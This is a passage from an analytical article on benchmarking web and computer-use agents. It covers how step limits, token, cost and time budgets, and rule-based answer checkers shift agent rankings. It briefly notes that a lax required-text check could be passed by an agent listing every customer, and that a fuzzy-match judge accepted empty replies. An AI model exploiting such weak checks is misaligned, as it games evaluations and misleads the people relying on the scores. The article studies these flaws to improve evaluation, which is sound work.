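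|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 55 | 8 | 90 |
| 15 | 42 | 30 | 22 | 74 |
| 20 | 48 | 14 | 38 | 55 |
| 30 | 51 | 4 | 55 | 33 |
| 50 | 52 | 0 | 66 | 14 |
| 100 | 52 | 0 | 70 | 2 |

With a 15-step limit A wins by 20 points, and with a 50-step limit B wins by 14. Their scores cross somewhere between 20 and 30 steps. Both results are correct, and A is the better agent for someone who can't allow more than 15 steps. But the 15-step result doesn't show that B is worse at finding things on the web.

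The unfinished runs show whether a longer limit could change the order. At 15 steps B trails by 20 points but has 74 runs still going, so it could easily overtake A. At 50 steps A trails by 14 points and has no runs left, so it can't catch up however long the limit. In general, a longer limit can put the trailing agent ahead only if its unfinished share is larger than its deficit. (This assumes that the longer limit continues the same runs. Fresh runs would differ a little by chance.)

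A longer step limit does sometimes change which agent scores higher. *SceneActBench* (2026) scored agents that act on 3D scenes at limits from 10 to 150 steps, and the ranking of the configurations changed as the limit grew. On one group of tasks, the longer limit raised scores by 15.7 to 79.2 points, depending on the configuration. In *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026), another benchmark outside the web, three methods kept the same ranking at every limit from the length of the shortest possible path to six steps more, though the two methods that learned from experience improved faster.

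### Agents that know their limit

To draw a success curve, researchers can run an agent once with a long limit and count how many tasks it had completed by each earlier step. This avoids a separate run for each limit, but the agent might have acted differently with fewer steps available. Let F₁₀₀(15) be the share of tasks completed by step 15 when the limit is 100, and F₁₅(15) the share when the limit is 15. The two are equal, apart from chance, if nothing in the model's input reveals the limit. If the prompt states the limit, or the harness counts down the remaining steps, a model can skip its last check and submit its best guess at step 14. F₁₅(15) may then be well above F₁₀₀(15), and the size of the difference may vary between models.

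The effect of a step limit also depends on how interrupted runs are scored. In *World Distillation for Scalable Device Control Benchmarking*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built SynthDCB, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated devices in a home, a car or a phone. They tested five strong models and first counted the goals met in runs that the agent had ended by turn 10. Then they stopped every run at turn 10, let the simulation continue, and counted the goals that were eventually met. The second count was between 19.0 and 44.8 points higher, depending on the model, because agents had often done everything necessary, such as setting an air conditioner, but kept going instead of ending the run. A 10-turn limit that failed every unfinished run would therefore have lowered some models' scores by more than twice as many points as others'.

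An agent that follows the same routine regardless of its step limit can run out of steps before finishing. In *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), written guidance led coding agents to reproduce and trace a bug before fixing it. With 50 steps, they could start this routine but often ran out before reaching the fix, and they did worse than if they had written a fix immediately. Their success rate was 23.4% at 50 steps and 30.8% at 100. Agents with a simpler guide made most of their gains between 25 and 50 steps. The team ran each of these limits only once, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the same explanation would apply to a web agent that reads many pages before it fills in a form.

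### Limits in use

Step limits range from 15 to 500, and researchers don't all count the same thing as a step. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) allows 100 steps for long tasks on the live web, and Kerboua and colleagues allow 50 on WebArena-Pro. WebShop, an older, simulated shop, has a default limit of 15, according to *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026). The limits for the two OSWorld benchmarks, which consist of desktop tasks, come from the *NorthCUA Technical Report*.

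| Benchmark | Limit | What counts as one step |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 15 | An action |
| WorkArena | 15 | An action |
| WebShop | 15 | A search or a click |
| SynthDCB | 20 | A turn, which can contain several tool calls |
| WebArena | 30 | An action |
| WebArena-Pro | 50 | A browser action |
| Odysseys | 100 | A call to the model, which can return several actions |
| OSWorld-Verified | 100 | A step, which can contain several actions |
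| OSWorld 2.0 | 500 | A step, which can contain several actions |

The same step limit can be loose for one agent and benchmark but tight for another. The agent in *Qwen-CUA* (2026) used an average of 14.2 of its 100 steps on OSWorld-Verified, so the limit could have stopped at most about 13% of its runs. On Odysseys, Opus 4.6 was also limited to 100 steps and used an average of 81.3.

Some comparisons put agents with different limits side by side. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) collects published runs on OSWorld in one table, where GPT-4o had 15 steps and UI-TARS-1.5 had 100. Scores on OSWorld-Verified from *OpenCUA* (2025) show how this can mislead:

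| Step limit | OpenCUA-32B | OpenAI CUA | UI-TARS-72B-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 29.7 | 26.0 | 24.0 |
| 50 | 34.1 | 31.3 | 25.8 |
| 100 | 34.8 | 31.4 | 27.1 |

OpenCUA-32B leads at every step limit the agents share. But its 15-step score is 1.6 points below the 50-step score of OpenAI's agent, so a list that showed only those two scores would rank it behind.

In the same experiment, Claude 4 Sonnet gained 12.7 points between 15 and 50 steps, nearly three times OpenCUA-32B's gain, then lost 2.4 points between 50 and 100. Since a success curve can't fall, the two scores probably come from separate runs, and the loss is small enough to be chance. Claude 4 Sonnet's successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, still improved between 50 and 100 steps, from 58.1% to 62.9% on OSWorld, according to *A11y-CUA Dataset* (2026). A limit that is long enough for one model may therefore be too short for the next.

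### Odysseys at 100 and 200 steps

Jang and colleagues built Odysseys because most web benchmarks use short tasks on a single site. They recruited 248 people, who labelled 2,380 stretches of their own browsing history as tasks. The team kept 696 of these and had GPT-5.4 combine related ones into longer assignments. The team also wrote 30 tasks and had GPT-5.4 expand single browsing sessions into 80 hard tasks. Of the final 200 tasks, 109 count as hard. One task is to make a spreadsheet of exactly ten knee surgeons in New York and leave each surgeon's profile page open in a tab. Another is to plan a trip to all 30 Major League Baseball stadiums. A model judge grades each task's requirements separately, and the scores below count a task as complete only if the agent met them all.

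The team tested eight models with the limit at 100 steps. Five of them did as follows:

| Model | Tasks completed (%) | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 44.5 | 81.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.5 | 64.4 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 31.0 | 80.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 13.5 | 78.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.5 | 41.7 |

The team then gave Opus 4.6 up to 200 steps. Its success rate was 50.5% by step 120, 59.5% by step 150, 67.0% by step 180 and 76.5% by step 200.

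Jang and colleagues describe this as a rise from 86 tasks to 153, but 44.5% of 200 is 89. Their results by difficulty also add up to 89, with Opus completing 44 easy, 33 medium and 12 hard tasks when allowed 100 steps. The gain was therefore 64 tasks. At least 50 of these must have been hard, since Opus had only 14 easy and medium tasks left to complete.

In the longer runs, Opus gained 15.0 points between steps 100 and 150 and another 17.0 between 150 and 200. For Opus, this contradicts Jang and colleagues, who write in their conclusion that performance plateaus as the limit grows. Progress in the 100-step runs had slowed after about step 80, so a slowdown just below the limit is evidently a poor guide to how an agent would perform with more steps.

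The other model tested with a longer limit was Qwen-3.5-9B, on 76 of the hard tasks. It completed one by step 100 and no more by step 200. On the same tasks, Opus went from about 10% at step 100 to 64.5% at step 200. Opus was ahead at both limits, but its lead grew from about 9 points to 63.

A limit above 200 steps couldn't help Qwen much either. Only 10.5% of its runs reached step 200, so even if all of them had eventually succeeded, its score would have been 11.8%. Jang and colleagues describe Qwen as switching between tabs without getting closer to meeting the requirements.

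For Opus, they calculate that the same assumption gives a maximum of 86.0%, or 19 more tasks than it completed. Since 29 of its runs used all 200 steps, the other ten must have already met every requirement. Unlike in the invented example, a run cut off by the limit can still pass on Odysseys, because the judge grades whatever the agent has done by then.

### Unfinished runs that were going nowhere

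Luo and colleagues tested three models on 1,502 WebShop tasks with limits of 15 and 30 steps. The reward ranges from 0 to 1 depending on how well the purchased product matches the request, and an agent that buys nothing gets 0.

| Model | Reward, 15 steps | Reward, 30 steps | Purchases, 15 steps | Purchases, 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.509 | 0.517 | 76.0% | 78.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.293 | 0.297 | 51.5% | 52.8% |
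| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.250 | 0.284 | 41.0% | 46.9% |

The order stays the same, though the gap between the lower two models shrinks from 0.043 to 0.013, which is small enough to be due to chance. The smallest model wins by a wide margin under both limits.

The shorter limit stopped many of the runs. GPT-OSS-20B used an average of 10.9 steps under the shorter limit and 19.4 under the longer one. The models always chose their most probable action, so the first 15 steps should have been the same both times. Each unfinished run could add at most 15 more, so at least 57% of its runs must have been unfinished at step 15. Yet the longer limit raised its purchases by only 5.9 points, and the share of its runs in which it alternated between the same two actions rose from 36.3% to 53.3%.

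A high number of unfinished runs doesn't by itself show that the step limit is too short. *SCOPE* (2025) tested an agent on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general assistants. Giving the agent 50% more steps raised its score only from 32.7% to 33.1%, and it still ran out of steps 250 times, compared with 255 before. When the team instead used their own method to improve the agent's prompts, it scored 57.0% and ran out of steps 139 times. The original prompts had led it to repeat the same mistakes until it reached the limit.

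Other experiments also found that extra steps soon stop helping. In *EpiBench* (2026), which tests agents on research tasks, success rose when the limit went from 5 tool calls to 10 but hardly changed at 15. The number of runs that failed because they reached the limit dropped sharply between 5 and 10 calls and only slightly after that. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) gave several methods five more steps each on WebArena, and their ranking stayed largely the same.

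### Five models, one of which needed more steps

SynthDCB's normal limit is 20 turns. To test whether this was enough, Zhu and colleagues took 180 tasks containing 259 achievable goals, selected 83 runs that had reached the limit, and let them continue for up to 50 turns in total. The goal success rate of each GPT model rose by 0.13 points, DeepSeek's by 3.1 and Gemini's by 14.7.

These percentages correspond to very different numbers of goals. The GPT models attempted each task three times, so 0.13 points is one extra goal in 777 attempts. DeepSeek and Gemini attempted each task once and met about 8 and 38 more of the 259 goals, respectively.

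Zhu and colleagues conclude that 20 turns balances performance and cost for most of the models. That seems right for measuring how well agents work within a budget. But the limit changes the gap between Gemini and a GPT model by more than 14 points, which matters when comparing whether they can reach these goals at all. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest score on the full benchmark even with 20 turns, so the limit probably understated its lead.

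### Why the typical successful run is a poor guide

BrowseComp is a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. In *Search More, Think Less*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) varied their agent's limit on this benchmark from 50 to 300 steps. The median length of successful runs hardly changed, while the median failed run ended at or near each limit.

Some runs succeed only with extra steps, even though the typical successful run is short. The agent's accuracy rose from 43.6% with 100 steps to 48.6% with 300. (Chen and colleagues also give the 100-step figure as 44.6%.) The median length of successful runs hides the late successes because there are so few of them. If 44 runs out of 100 succeed early and five more succeed late, the median moves only two or three places along the list of successful runs ordered by length. Examining the unfinished runs and continuing some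 of them is a better way to see whether the limit is preventing successes.

The step limit also affects how Chen and colleagues' agent compares with Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent of similar size that scored 43.4% on BrowseComp. Chen and colleagues' agent is level with it at 100 steps and 5.2 points ahead at 300. On GAIA, where the tasks are shorter, the longer limit added only 0.9 points to its score.

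### Training with a growing limit

How well an agent uses a long limit depends partly on the limit it had in training. In *Thinking vs. Doing*, Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) had Gemma 3 12B attempt web tasks, then trained it to imitate its successful runs. With a limit of 5 steps in training, the agent learned quickly but later tended to stop too early in tests that allowed up to 30. With a limit of 20, it learned slowly. Its successful runs often included aimless clicks, which it also learned to imitate.

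Their solution was to start with a short limit and raise it. The agent had 10 steps in the first round of training, 20 in the second and 30 from then on in the smaller experiments, and the larger ones also went from 10 to 30. It could first learn direct routes and later learn to go back and try something else. These are the percentages of tasks that the same model completed after different training:

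| Limit in training | WebVoyager (427 tasks) | WebArena (812 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 55.8 | 18.3 |
| Always 10 steps | 59.1 | 23.8 |
| Always 30 steps | 45.2 | 19.0 |
| Rising from 10 to 30 | 64.8 | 26.1 |

Training with a growing step limit clearly beats training with a constant limit of 30, which made the model worse on WebVoyager than it was before training. The advantage over a constant limit of 10 is less certain. It is about 19 tasks on WebArena, which could be chance, and 5.7 points on WebVoyager, a little under two standard errors.

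The results also vary by site. On Allrecipes, a recipe site, the agent with the growing limit scored 57.1% and the agent with a constant 10 steps scored 25.7%. On Amazon, the agent with the growing limit did worse, scoring 48.3% against 74.1%. Shen and colleagues noticed that on some familiar sites this agent went to search engines instead of using the site's own filters. There are only about 30 tasks per site, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

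Some agents stop before they reach the step limit. In a smaller test on 62 WebArena tasks, Shen and colleagues prompted the untrained model to think again whenever it signalled that it had finished. Its success rate rose from about 23% to at least 28%, or roughly three more tasks. A longer limit alone would not have helped in those runs, because the agent had ended them itself.

### When a limit binds unequally

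A step limit is most likely to distort a comparison when the tasks are long and the agents fail in different ways. On Odysseys, Opus 4.6 reached the 100-step limit on 39% of tasks. It often kept gathering information until it had no steps left to write the document the user wanted. GPT-5.4 met none of the requirements on seven tasks, and on four of those it wrote a detailed plan and then stopped after a few steps. A longer limit can help an agent that runs out of steps, but not one that stops early.

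Agents also differ in how many actions they take per step. On Odysseys, GPT-5.4 returned about two actions per call and Opus always returned one, so GPT-5.4 could take about twice as many actions in the same 100 steps.

The most likely reversal in the Odysseys results is between GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.4 leads by 2.5 points (five tasks), but Sonnet used an average of 80 steps to GPT-5.4's 64. A 200-step limit could put Sonnet ahead if its unfinished runs were progressing as Opus's were, but it would change nothing if they were more like Qwen's. Jang and colleagues didn't extend either model's runs.

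If an agent doesn't know its step limit, a longer limit can't affect the runs it ended itself, so testing a longer limit only requires continuing the unfinished runs. Running Opus 4.6 for 100 steps took about 30 minutes and $2.50 per task, so continuing a model's unfinished runs could cost a few hundred dollars at most.

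## Should agents be given equal steps, tokens, money or time?

The right budget depends on the purpose of the comparison. Equal tokens suit comparisons of methods that run on the same model, equal money suits buyers, and equal time suits users waiting for results. To measure the most that agents can do, researchers need to give each one a budget so large that increasing it wouldn't improve the results. Step limits are the usual choice, but one agent's step can cost several times as much as another's. On one set of long desktop tasks, two agents took about 100 steps each, but one generated six times as much text and cost nearly three times as much.

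### What counts as a step

A benchmark could define a step as a call to the model, a batch of actions or a single action. For example, an agent that clicks on a search box, types a query and presses Enter can look at the page after each action, which takes three calls, or send all three actions as a batch in one call. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) measured how fast agents complete desktop tasks and counted calls, batches and actions separately. Muse Spark 1.1, at its highest reasoning setting, averaged 26 calls, 70 batches and 146 actions per task.

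The same model can also use very different numbers of steps to get the same score. GPT-6 Astra, at its highest setting, averaged 7.1 batches per task. When the team made it look at the screen after every action, it averaged 16.5 batches and still scored 91.6%. A tight step limit would have lowered the second version's score much more.

Steps also differ in how much reasoning goes into them. Kimi K3 at its maximum setting wrote about 890 tokens per batch, while Gemini 3.8 Flash at low effort wrote about 94. Some agents make extra calls to plan or store memories, which a step count usually leaves out.

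To see how these differences add up, suppose two agents each take 20 steps. At every step, Agent A reads a 5,000-token page and writes 100 tokens. Agent B reads 20,000 tokens per step, because it keeps earlier pages in its prompt, and writes 1,000. After the task, B makes one more call, which reads 60,000 tokens and writes 2,000 tokens of notes for later tasks. Input costs $2 per million tokens and output costs $10.

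| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 20 | 20 |
| Input tokens while browsing | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| Output tokens while browsing | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Tokens for the memory call | 0 | 62,000 |
| Total tokens | 102,000 | 482,000 |
| Cost | $0.22 | $1.14 |

B uses 4.7 times as many tokens as A but costs 5.2 times as much, because output tokens are more expensive than input tokens. *OS-SPEAR* (2026), a toolkit for testing agents that operate computers and phones, accounts for this by counting each output token as three input tokens. But the actual price ratio varies by model. In September 2025, according to *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, it was eight for GPT-5 and five for Claude Opus 4.1. An output token from Opus also cost 7.5 times as much as one from GPT-5, so giving different models equal tokens can be far from giving them equal money.

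### A plain agent with a similar token budget

When agents use the same model, tokens are a reasonable common unit, and counting them can change whether a method appears worthwhile. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* compares a plain agent with agents that use one of three add-on modules. AWM writes down workflows in ordinary language, ASI turns successful runs into short Python functions that the agent can call, and ReasoningBank stores lessons from successes and failures. All three learn during the test, so the agent uses tokens on them in every task.

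The team gave the agents with modules 10 steps and the plain agent 15, expecting the extra steps to cost no more than the modules did. It also removed duplicated text from the accessibility trees that the plain agent read. The team ran each configuration three times on 655 tasks from four WebArena sites. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, with thousands of tokens per task in brackets. The token counts include every model call, whether for browsing or for writing, retrieving and checking memories.

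| Method | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen 3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent, 15 steps | 44.8 (73.6) | 32.7 (90.2) | 42.1 (95.5) |
| AWM, 10 steps | 39.3 (99.3) | 27.0 (88.5) | 38.0 (115.0) |
| ASI, 10 steps | 41.0 (107.3) | 29.0 (99.8) | 40.2 (125.8) |
| ReasoningBank, 10 steps | 39.3 (82.6) | 24.6 (81.0) | 37.0 (101.9) |

The plain agent scored highest with every model, but the budgets matched only roughly. With GPT-5.4-mini, the plain agent used 11% more tokens than ReasoningBank. On WorkArena, where the team tested only Qwen, the plain agent and ReasoningBank tied at 55.6%.

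Modules add to token use in two ways. On the shopping site, with Gemini, ASI's own calls used about 20,500 tokens per task. Browsing also used more tokens, 62,300 compared with 48,000 for a plain agent with the same 10 steps and untrimmed pages, because the harness included descriptions of the stored functions in the prompt at every step.

Someone who favours modules could object that the plain agent won because the team chose to give it 50% more steps. The team's defence is that nobody can fix a task's token cost in advance, so the step limit is the most practical way to let a plain agent spend what it saves. The extra steps do explain its lead. With Gemini, a plain agent with 10 steps and untrimmed pages averaged 41.4%, and five more steps took it to 45.4%. But at 10 steps each, it was already level with ASI's 41.0%, and ASI used almost half as many tokens again. (ASI did help on one site,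 the back office of the online store, where it led by 52.8% to 48.7% at equal steps.)

The team also checked whether the result held at higher limits, running Qwen on three of the sites with 15 steps for the modules and 20 for the plain agent. The plain agent averaged 48.6% at 106,200 tokens per task, and ASI averaged 47.4% at 145,600. The 1.2-point lead is about six of the 475 tasks and could easily be chance, but it is much harder to explain the plain agent's use of 27% fewer tokens that way. In the main experiment, the plain agent had scored 47.4% on the same sites with 15 steps and about 93,100 tokens. So at 15 steps each, the two were level again, and ASI used 56% more tokens.

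This is good evidence against paying for these modules on tasks like WebArena's, which rarely depend on one another. Memory could be worth more where later tasks need information from earlier ones, as the team acknowledges. The cost of a skill library built once, before the agent starts its tasks, would also have to be counted differently, because it is spread over many uses.

### Score per step

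Another approach is to leave the budgets unequal and divide each agent's score by what it used. Jang and colleagues do this for Odysseys with a measure called trajectory efficiency:

E = (s₁/n₁ + s₂/n₂ + … + s_N/n_N) / N

Here sᵢ is the share of task i's requirements that the agent met, nᵢ is the number of steps it took and N is the number of tasks. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Tasks completed | Requirements met, on average | Trajectory efficiency |
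|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 44.5 | 68.9 | 1.06 |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.5 | 55.4 | 1.15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 31.0 | 49.8 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.5 | 38.4 | 1.12 |

GPT-5.4 scores higher than Opus 4.6 on efficiency, although its task completion rate is 11 points lower. GPT-5.4-mini also scores higher than Opus, although it completes fewer than a quarter as many tasks as Opus does. The formula favours short runs even when they leave the task unfinished. An agent that meets half the requirements in 20 steps gets 2.5% for that task, while one that meets them all in 80 steps gets 1.25%. Most people who wanted the task done would prefer the second agent.

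GPT-5.4's lead also depends on counting calls rather than actions, since it sends about twice as many actions per call as Opus. Dividing 1.15% by its average of 2.03 actions gives about 0.57% per action, roughly half of Opus's figure. This is an estimate, because the number of actions per call varies between tasks. Counting calls makes sense for a user who is waiting, since every call takes time, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.4 found a shorter route through the websites.

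### Three units on one benchmark

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and collaborators, has 108 desktop tasks, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. Three of the agents could send several actions per step, with a limit of 500 steps. The last three rows below show the average use per attempt divided by the success rate, so they include the resources used in failed attempts.

| | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
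|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 20.6% | 18.2% | 13.0% |
| Steps per attempt | 103 | 161 | 95 |
| Output tokens per attempt | 224,000 | 150,000 | 37,100 |
| Cost per attempt | $72.40 | $33.60 | $25.50 |
| Steps per completed task | 500 | 883 | 732 |
| Output tokens per completed task | 1,087,000 | 824,000 | 285,000 |
| Cost per completed task | $351 | $185 | $196 |

Opus 4.8 completes the most tasks and takes the fewest steps per completed task. GPT-5.5 uses by far the fewest output tokens. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 cost almost the same per completed task, and one more completion would put GPT-5.5 ahead. GPT-5.5's advantage is much smaller in dollars than in output tokens, partly because input tokens are billed too.

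Steps are a particularly poor guide to cost here. When Opus 4.8 was limited to one action per step, it averaged 190 steps instead of 103, but the cost per attempt rose only from about $72 to $76.

A low cost per completed task isn't enough to recommend an agent, either. MiniMax M3 cost about $2.40 per attempt and completed 4.6% of the tasks, so each success cost about $52. That is cheaper than any agent in the table, but it's of little use to someone whose task is among the 95% it failed. GPT-5.5's success rate was about 14% whether the limit was 150, 300 or 500 steps, so a larger budget would probably not have brought it level with Opus.

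### Success against cost

A curve of success against dollars spent, like the success curve for steps, avoids choosing one budget for everyone. The height at which the curve flattens out shows what the agent can do without a spending limit. The heights of two curves at $1 per task show which agent is better value at that budget. If the curves cross, which agent is better depends on the budget.

Most evaluations produce only one point per configuration, which is its average cost and score. A configuration drops out if another scores at least as well for no more money, and the ones that remain form the Pareto frontier. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) also draws straight lines between points on the frontier, because a user can mix two agents. Sending a random share p of tasks to agent 1 and the rest to agent 2 gives, on average:

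success = p × F₁ + (1 − p) × F₂  and  cost = p × C₁ + (1 − p) × C₂

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports such results for 22 combinations of model and harness on Online-Mind2Web. Only the first three in this table are on the frontier.

| Model and harness | Score | Cost of all 300 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, SeeAct | 26.7% | $5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Browser-Use | 29.0% | $9 |
| GPT-5, SeeAct | 42.3% | $171 |
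| Claude Sonnet 4, Browser-Use | 40.0% | $1,577 |

The 2.3-point gap between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 is too small to mean much, but the ninefold difference in cost is real. Much of that difference comes from the harness, since Sonnet 4 cost only $246 with SeeAct. Splitting tasks between agents also works well here. Sending half to Gemini with Browser-Use and half to GPT-5 should score about 35.7% for $90, whereas o4-mini at low effort in SeeAct scored 31.7% for $162.

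The differences are even larger on AssistantBench, whose web tasks take people several minutes each. On a subset of 33 tasks, o3 scored 38.8% for $15, and Claude Opus 4.1 with high reasoning effort scored 13.8% for $780. Opus scored low partly because an instruction not to guess led it to withhold some correct answers.

Across nine benchmarks, many of them unrelated to the web, higher reasoning effort failed to improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. On Online-Mind2Web, it changed scores by −0.7 to +2.0 points, differences small enough to be due to chance. With SeeAct, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 36.7% at both effort settings, but the cost rose from $246 to $326.

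These models and prices date from 2025, and o3's price had already fallen by 80% since its release. A comparison in dollars therefore goes out of date unless it also reports input and output tokens, so that readers can apply new prices. The choice of unit also affects the results. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for tokens in three of eight benchmarks, but for dollars in only one.

### Time for the user

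Neither cost nor steps predicts reliably how long a user will wait. Aggarwal and colleagues ran agents on identical virtual machines and timed them from receiving the instruction to stopping. These four had nearly the same score on 50 OSWorld tasks:

| Model and reasoning effort | Score | Seconds per task | Cost per task | Batches per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, highest | 91.6% | 127 | $0.71 | 7.1 |
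| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 91.6% | 127 | $0.11 | 16.6 |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 91.6% | 136 | $0.66 | 19.9 |
| Kimi K3, maximum | 89.6% | 444 | $0.50 | 11.7 |

Gemini takes as long as Astra and costs less than a sixth as much, although it uses more than twice as many batches. Kimi uses fewer batches than Gemini but takes 3.5 times as long. Gemini is clearly the best value on these tasks, but that doesn't carry over to harder ones. On 52 tasks from *OSWorld 2.0*, Gemini at low effort scored 35.3% and Astra at its highest effort scored 76.9%. Gemini at medium effort reached 59.9% for $2.92 per task in 34 minutes, while Astra at high effort reached 75.0% for $7.39 in 15 minutes, so the choice could reasonably depend on whether money or time is more limited.

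More reasoning can save time. Raising Gemini 3 Flash Preview from low to medium reasoning effort increased its score on the OSWorld tasks from 33.6% to 57.6% and cut its average time from 492 seconds to 268. At low effort, it kept repeating actions that didn't work, such as entering spreadsheet text through key combinations, and these extra calls took longer than the additional reasoning did at medium effort.

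Time is also the hardest budget to match, because some of it comes from the test software. OSWorld's standard software pauses for two seconds after every action, which adds the most time to agents that act in many small steps. But removing the pause can also slow an agent down. When Aggarwal and colleagues built a version that returned screenshots within milliseconds, Astra's average time at low effort rose from 89.5 to 99.0 seconds, because the screenshots sometimes arrived before the application had responded and Astra had to look again.

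## How often do rule-based checkers give the wrong verdict, and whom does that hurt?

Rule-based checkers mark a noticeable share of successful runs as failures, and that share depends on the benchmark and on how the agent presents its answers. When people reviewed GPT 5.5's runs on a subset of WebArena, they found that the checkers had missed between 16% and 25% of its successes. A small sample of recorded failures on WorkArena contained no such errors. If checkers miss the same share of every agent's successes, strong agents lose more points than weak ones because they have more successes to lose. The errors can put the wrong agent first only if checkers miss a larger share of one agent's successes than of another's.

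### Five ways to check a run

A checker can make two kinds of mistake. A false negative is a successful run that it records as a failure, and a false positive is a failed run that it records as a success. WebArena's checks are open to both. These examples come from Zhou and colleagues:

| Check | Task | What the run needs in order to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Name the customer with the most cancellations | The answer is identical to "Samantha Jones" |
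| Required text | Find the name and email of the customer with a given phone number | The answer contains "Sean Miller" and "sean@gmail.com" |
| Fuzzy match | Compare the walking and driving times between two places | GPT-4 judges the answer equivalent to "walking: 2h58min" and "driving: 21min" |
| URL | Open the code changes assigned to me for review | The browser is at the address of that list |
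| Page or database state | Post a question about needing a car in NYC | The latest post is in the "nyc" forum and contains "a car in NYC" |

Exact matching rejects a correct answer written as a full sentence, such as "The customer is Samantha Jones" instead of "Samantha Jones". It rarely accepts a wrong answer unless the reference answer is wrong.

Checking for required text, by contrast, can pass wrong answers. An agent that can't tell which customer has the phone number could list every customer in the shop and pass, because the list would include Sean Miller's details. According to *Surfer 2* (2025), a paper on an agent for browsers and other software, 176 WebArena tasks use required text and only 45 use exact matching.

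Fuzzy matching handles differences in wording better, but it can pass an agent that does nothing. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that the model doing the matching accepted an empty reply on WebArena's impossible tasks.

A URL check can fail an agent that opens the right list at a slightly different address, such as one with a sorting option added. It can also pass an agent that never finished. ServiceNow's *v1.0.0*, the documentation for a repaired version of WebArena, describes an agent that reaches the step limit while it happens to be on the right page. The original check passes it. (This is a debatable case, since a user who asked for the page would have it open.)

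A state check covers only the records its author chose, so an agent that posts the question about the car passes even if it also deletes someone else's post. The same check fails an agent that writes "New York" instead of "NYC".

Ambiguous instructions cause some of the wrong verdicts. One WebArena task asks for the "full address" of every US international airport within a 60 km drive of Niagara Falls, and agents interpreted "full address" differently. The repaired version asks for each airport's name, state and zip code. ServiceNow's example of the problem is an answer that gives the Buffalo airport's street, town and county, but this answer would fail even in the new format because it omits the second airport in the repaired reference. *WebChoreArena* (2025), a benchmark of more tedious tasks in the style of WebArena, also reports that vague instructions caused reasonable answers to be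 marked as failures.

Checkers are sometimes right to reject an answer, though. Zhu, Jin and colleagues count it as a true failure when the agent ignores a format the task specifies.

### From true success to recorded success

Suppose an agent truly succeeds on a share s of the tasks. The checker misses a share b of those successes, so they contribute s(1 − b) to the recorded score. The agent fails on the other 1 − s, and the checker wrongly passes a share a of those. Adding the two gives

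recorded success = s(1 − b) + (1 − s)a = a + s(1 − a − b)

Let a be the share of failed runs that the checker marks as successes, and b the share of successful runs that it marks as failures. If two agents have the same a and the same b, the recorded gap between them is the true gap multiplied by 1 − a − b. With a at 5% and b at 20%, a true lead of 40% to 36% becomes a recorded lead of 35% to 32%. The order stays the same as long as a and b add up to less than 100%.

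Unequal error rates can reverse the order. Suppose that Agent A explains its answers in full sentences, Agent B gives bare values, and the checker never passes a failed run:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| True success, s | 40% | 36% |
| Successes missed, b | 25% | 10% |
| Failures passed, a | 0% | 0% |
| Recorded success | 30% | 32.4% |

A checker can reverse the ranking of two agents if it wrongly rejects more of one agent's successes. If agent A completes 40% of tasks and agent B completes 36%, A is 4 points better. But if the checker rejects 25% of A's successes and 10% of B's, and never passes a failed task, A scores 30% and B scores 32.4%. With B's rejection rate at 10%, B scores higher whenever A's is above 19%.

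Even when a checker's error rates are the same for every agent, they change agents' scores by different amounts. If the checker misses 20% of successes, an agent that truly completes 15% of the tasks loses 3 points, and one that completes 80% loses 16. Without false positives, no agent could score above 80% on such a benchmark. Missed successes hardly mattered when the best WebArena agent scored 14%, but they matter much more now that several published scores exceed 70%. False positives raise scores and help weak agents most. If the checker passes 5% of failures and misses no successes, the 15% agent gains 4.25 points and the 80% agent gains 1.

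A developer can also raise an agent's score by lowering b. A prompt that clarifies the answer format, like the one in *cotomi Act*, could increase an agent's WebArena score without making it better at using websites.

### A review of 150 recorded failures

To find out how often failure verdicts are wrong, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed 150 public runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. They shuffled the available runs and drew from each agent in turn, so that no single agent dominated the sample. (For OSWorld's desktop tasks, they took equal numbers from three agents and spread them across applications.)

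Two language models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, separately labelled every run from its reasoning, actions and screenshots. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the runs without seeing the models' labels or each other's. These included all 74 runs for which the models gave different verdicts or causes of failure, and 30 for which their labels matched. The final labels for these 104 runs came from human agreement or a majority vote, and the other 46 runs kept the verdict the two models shared.

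| Benchmark | Failures reviewed | Agent had succeeded | Task was broken | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
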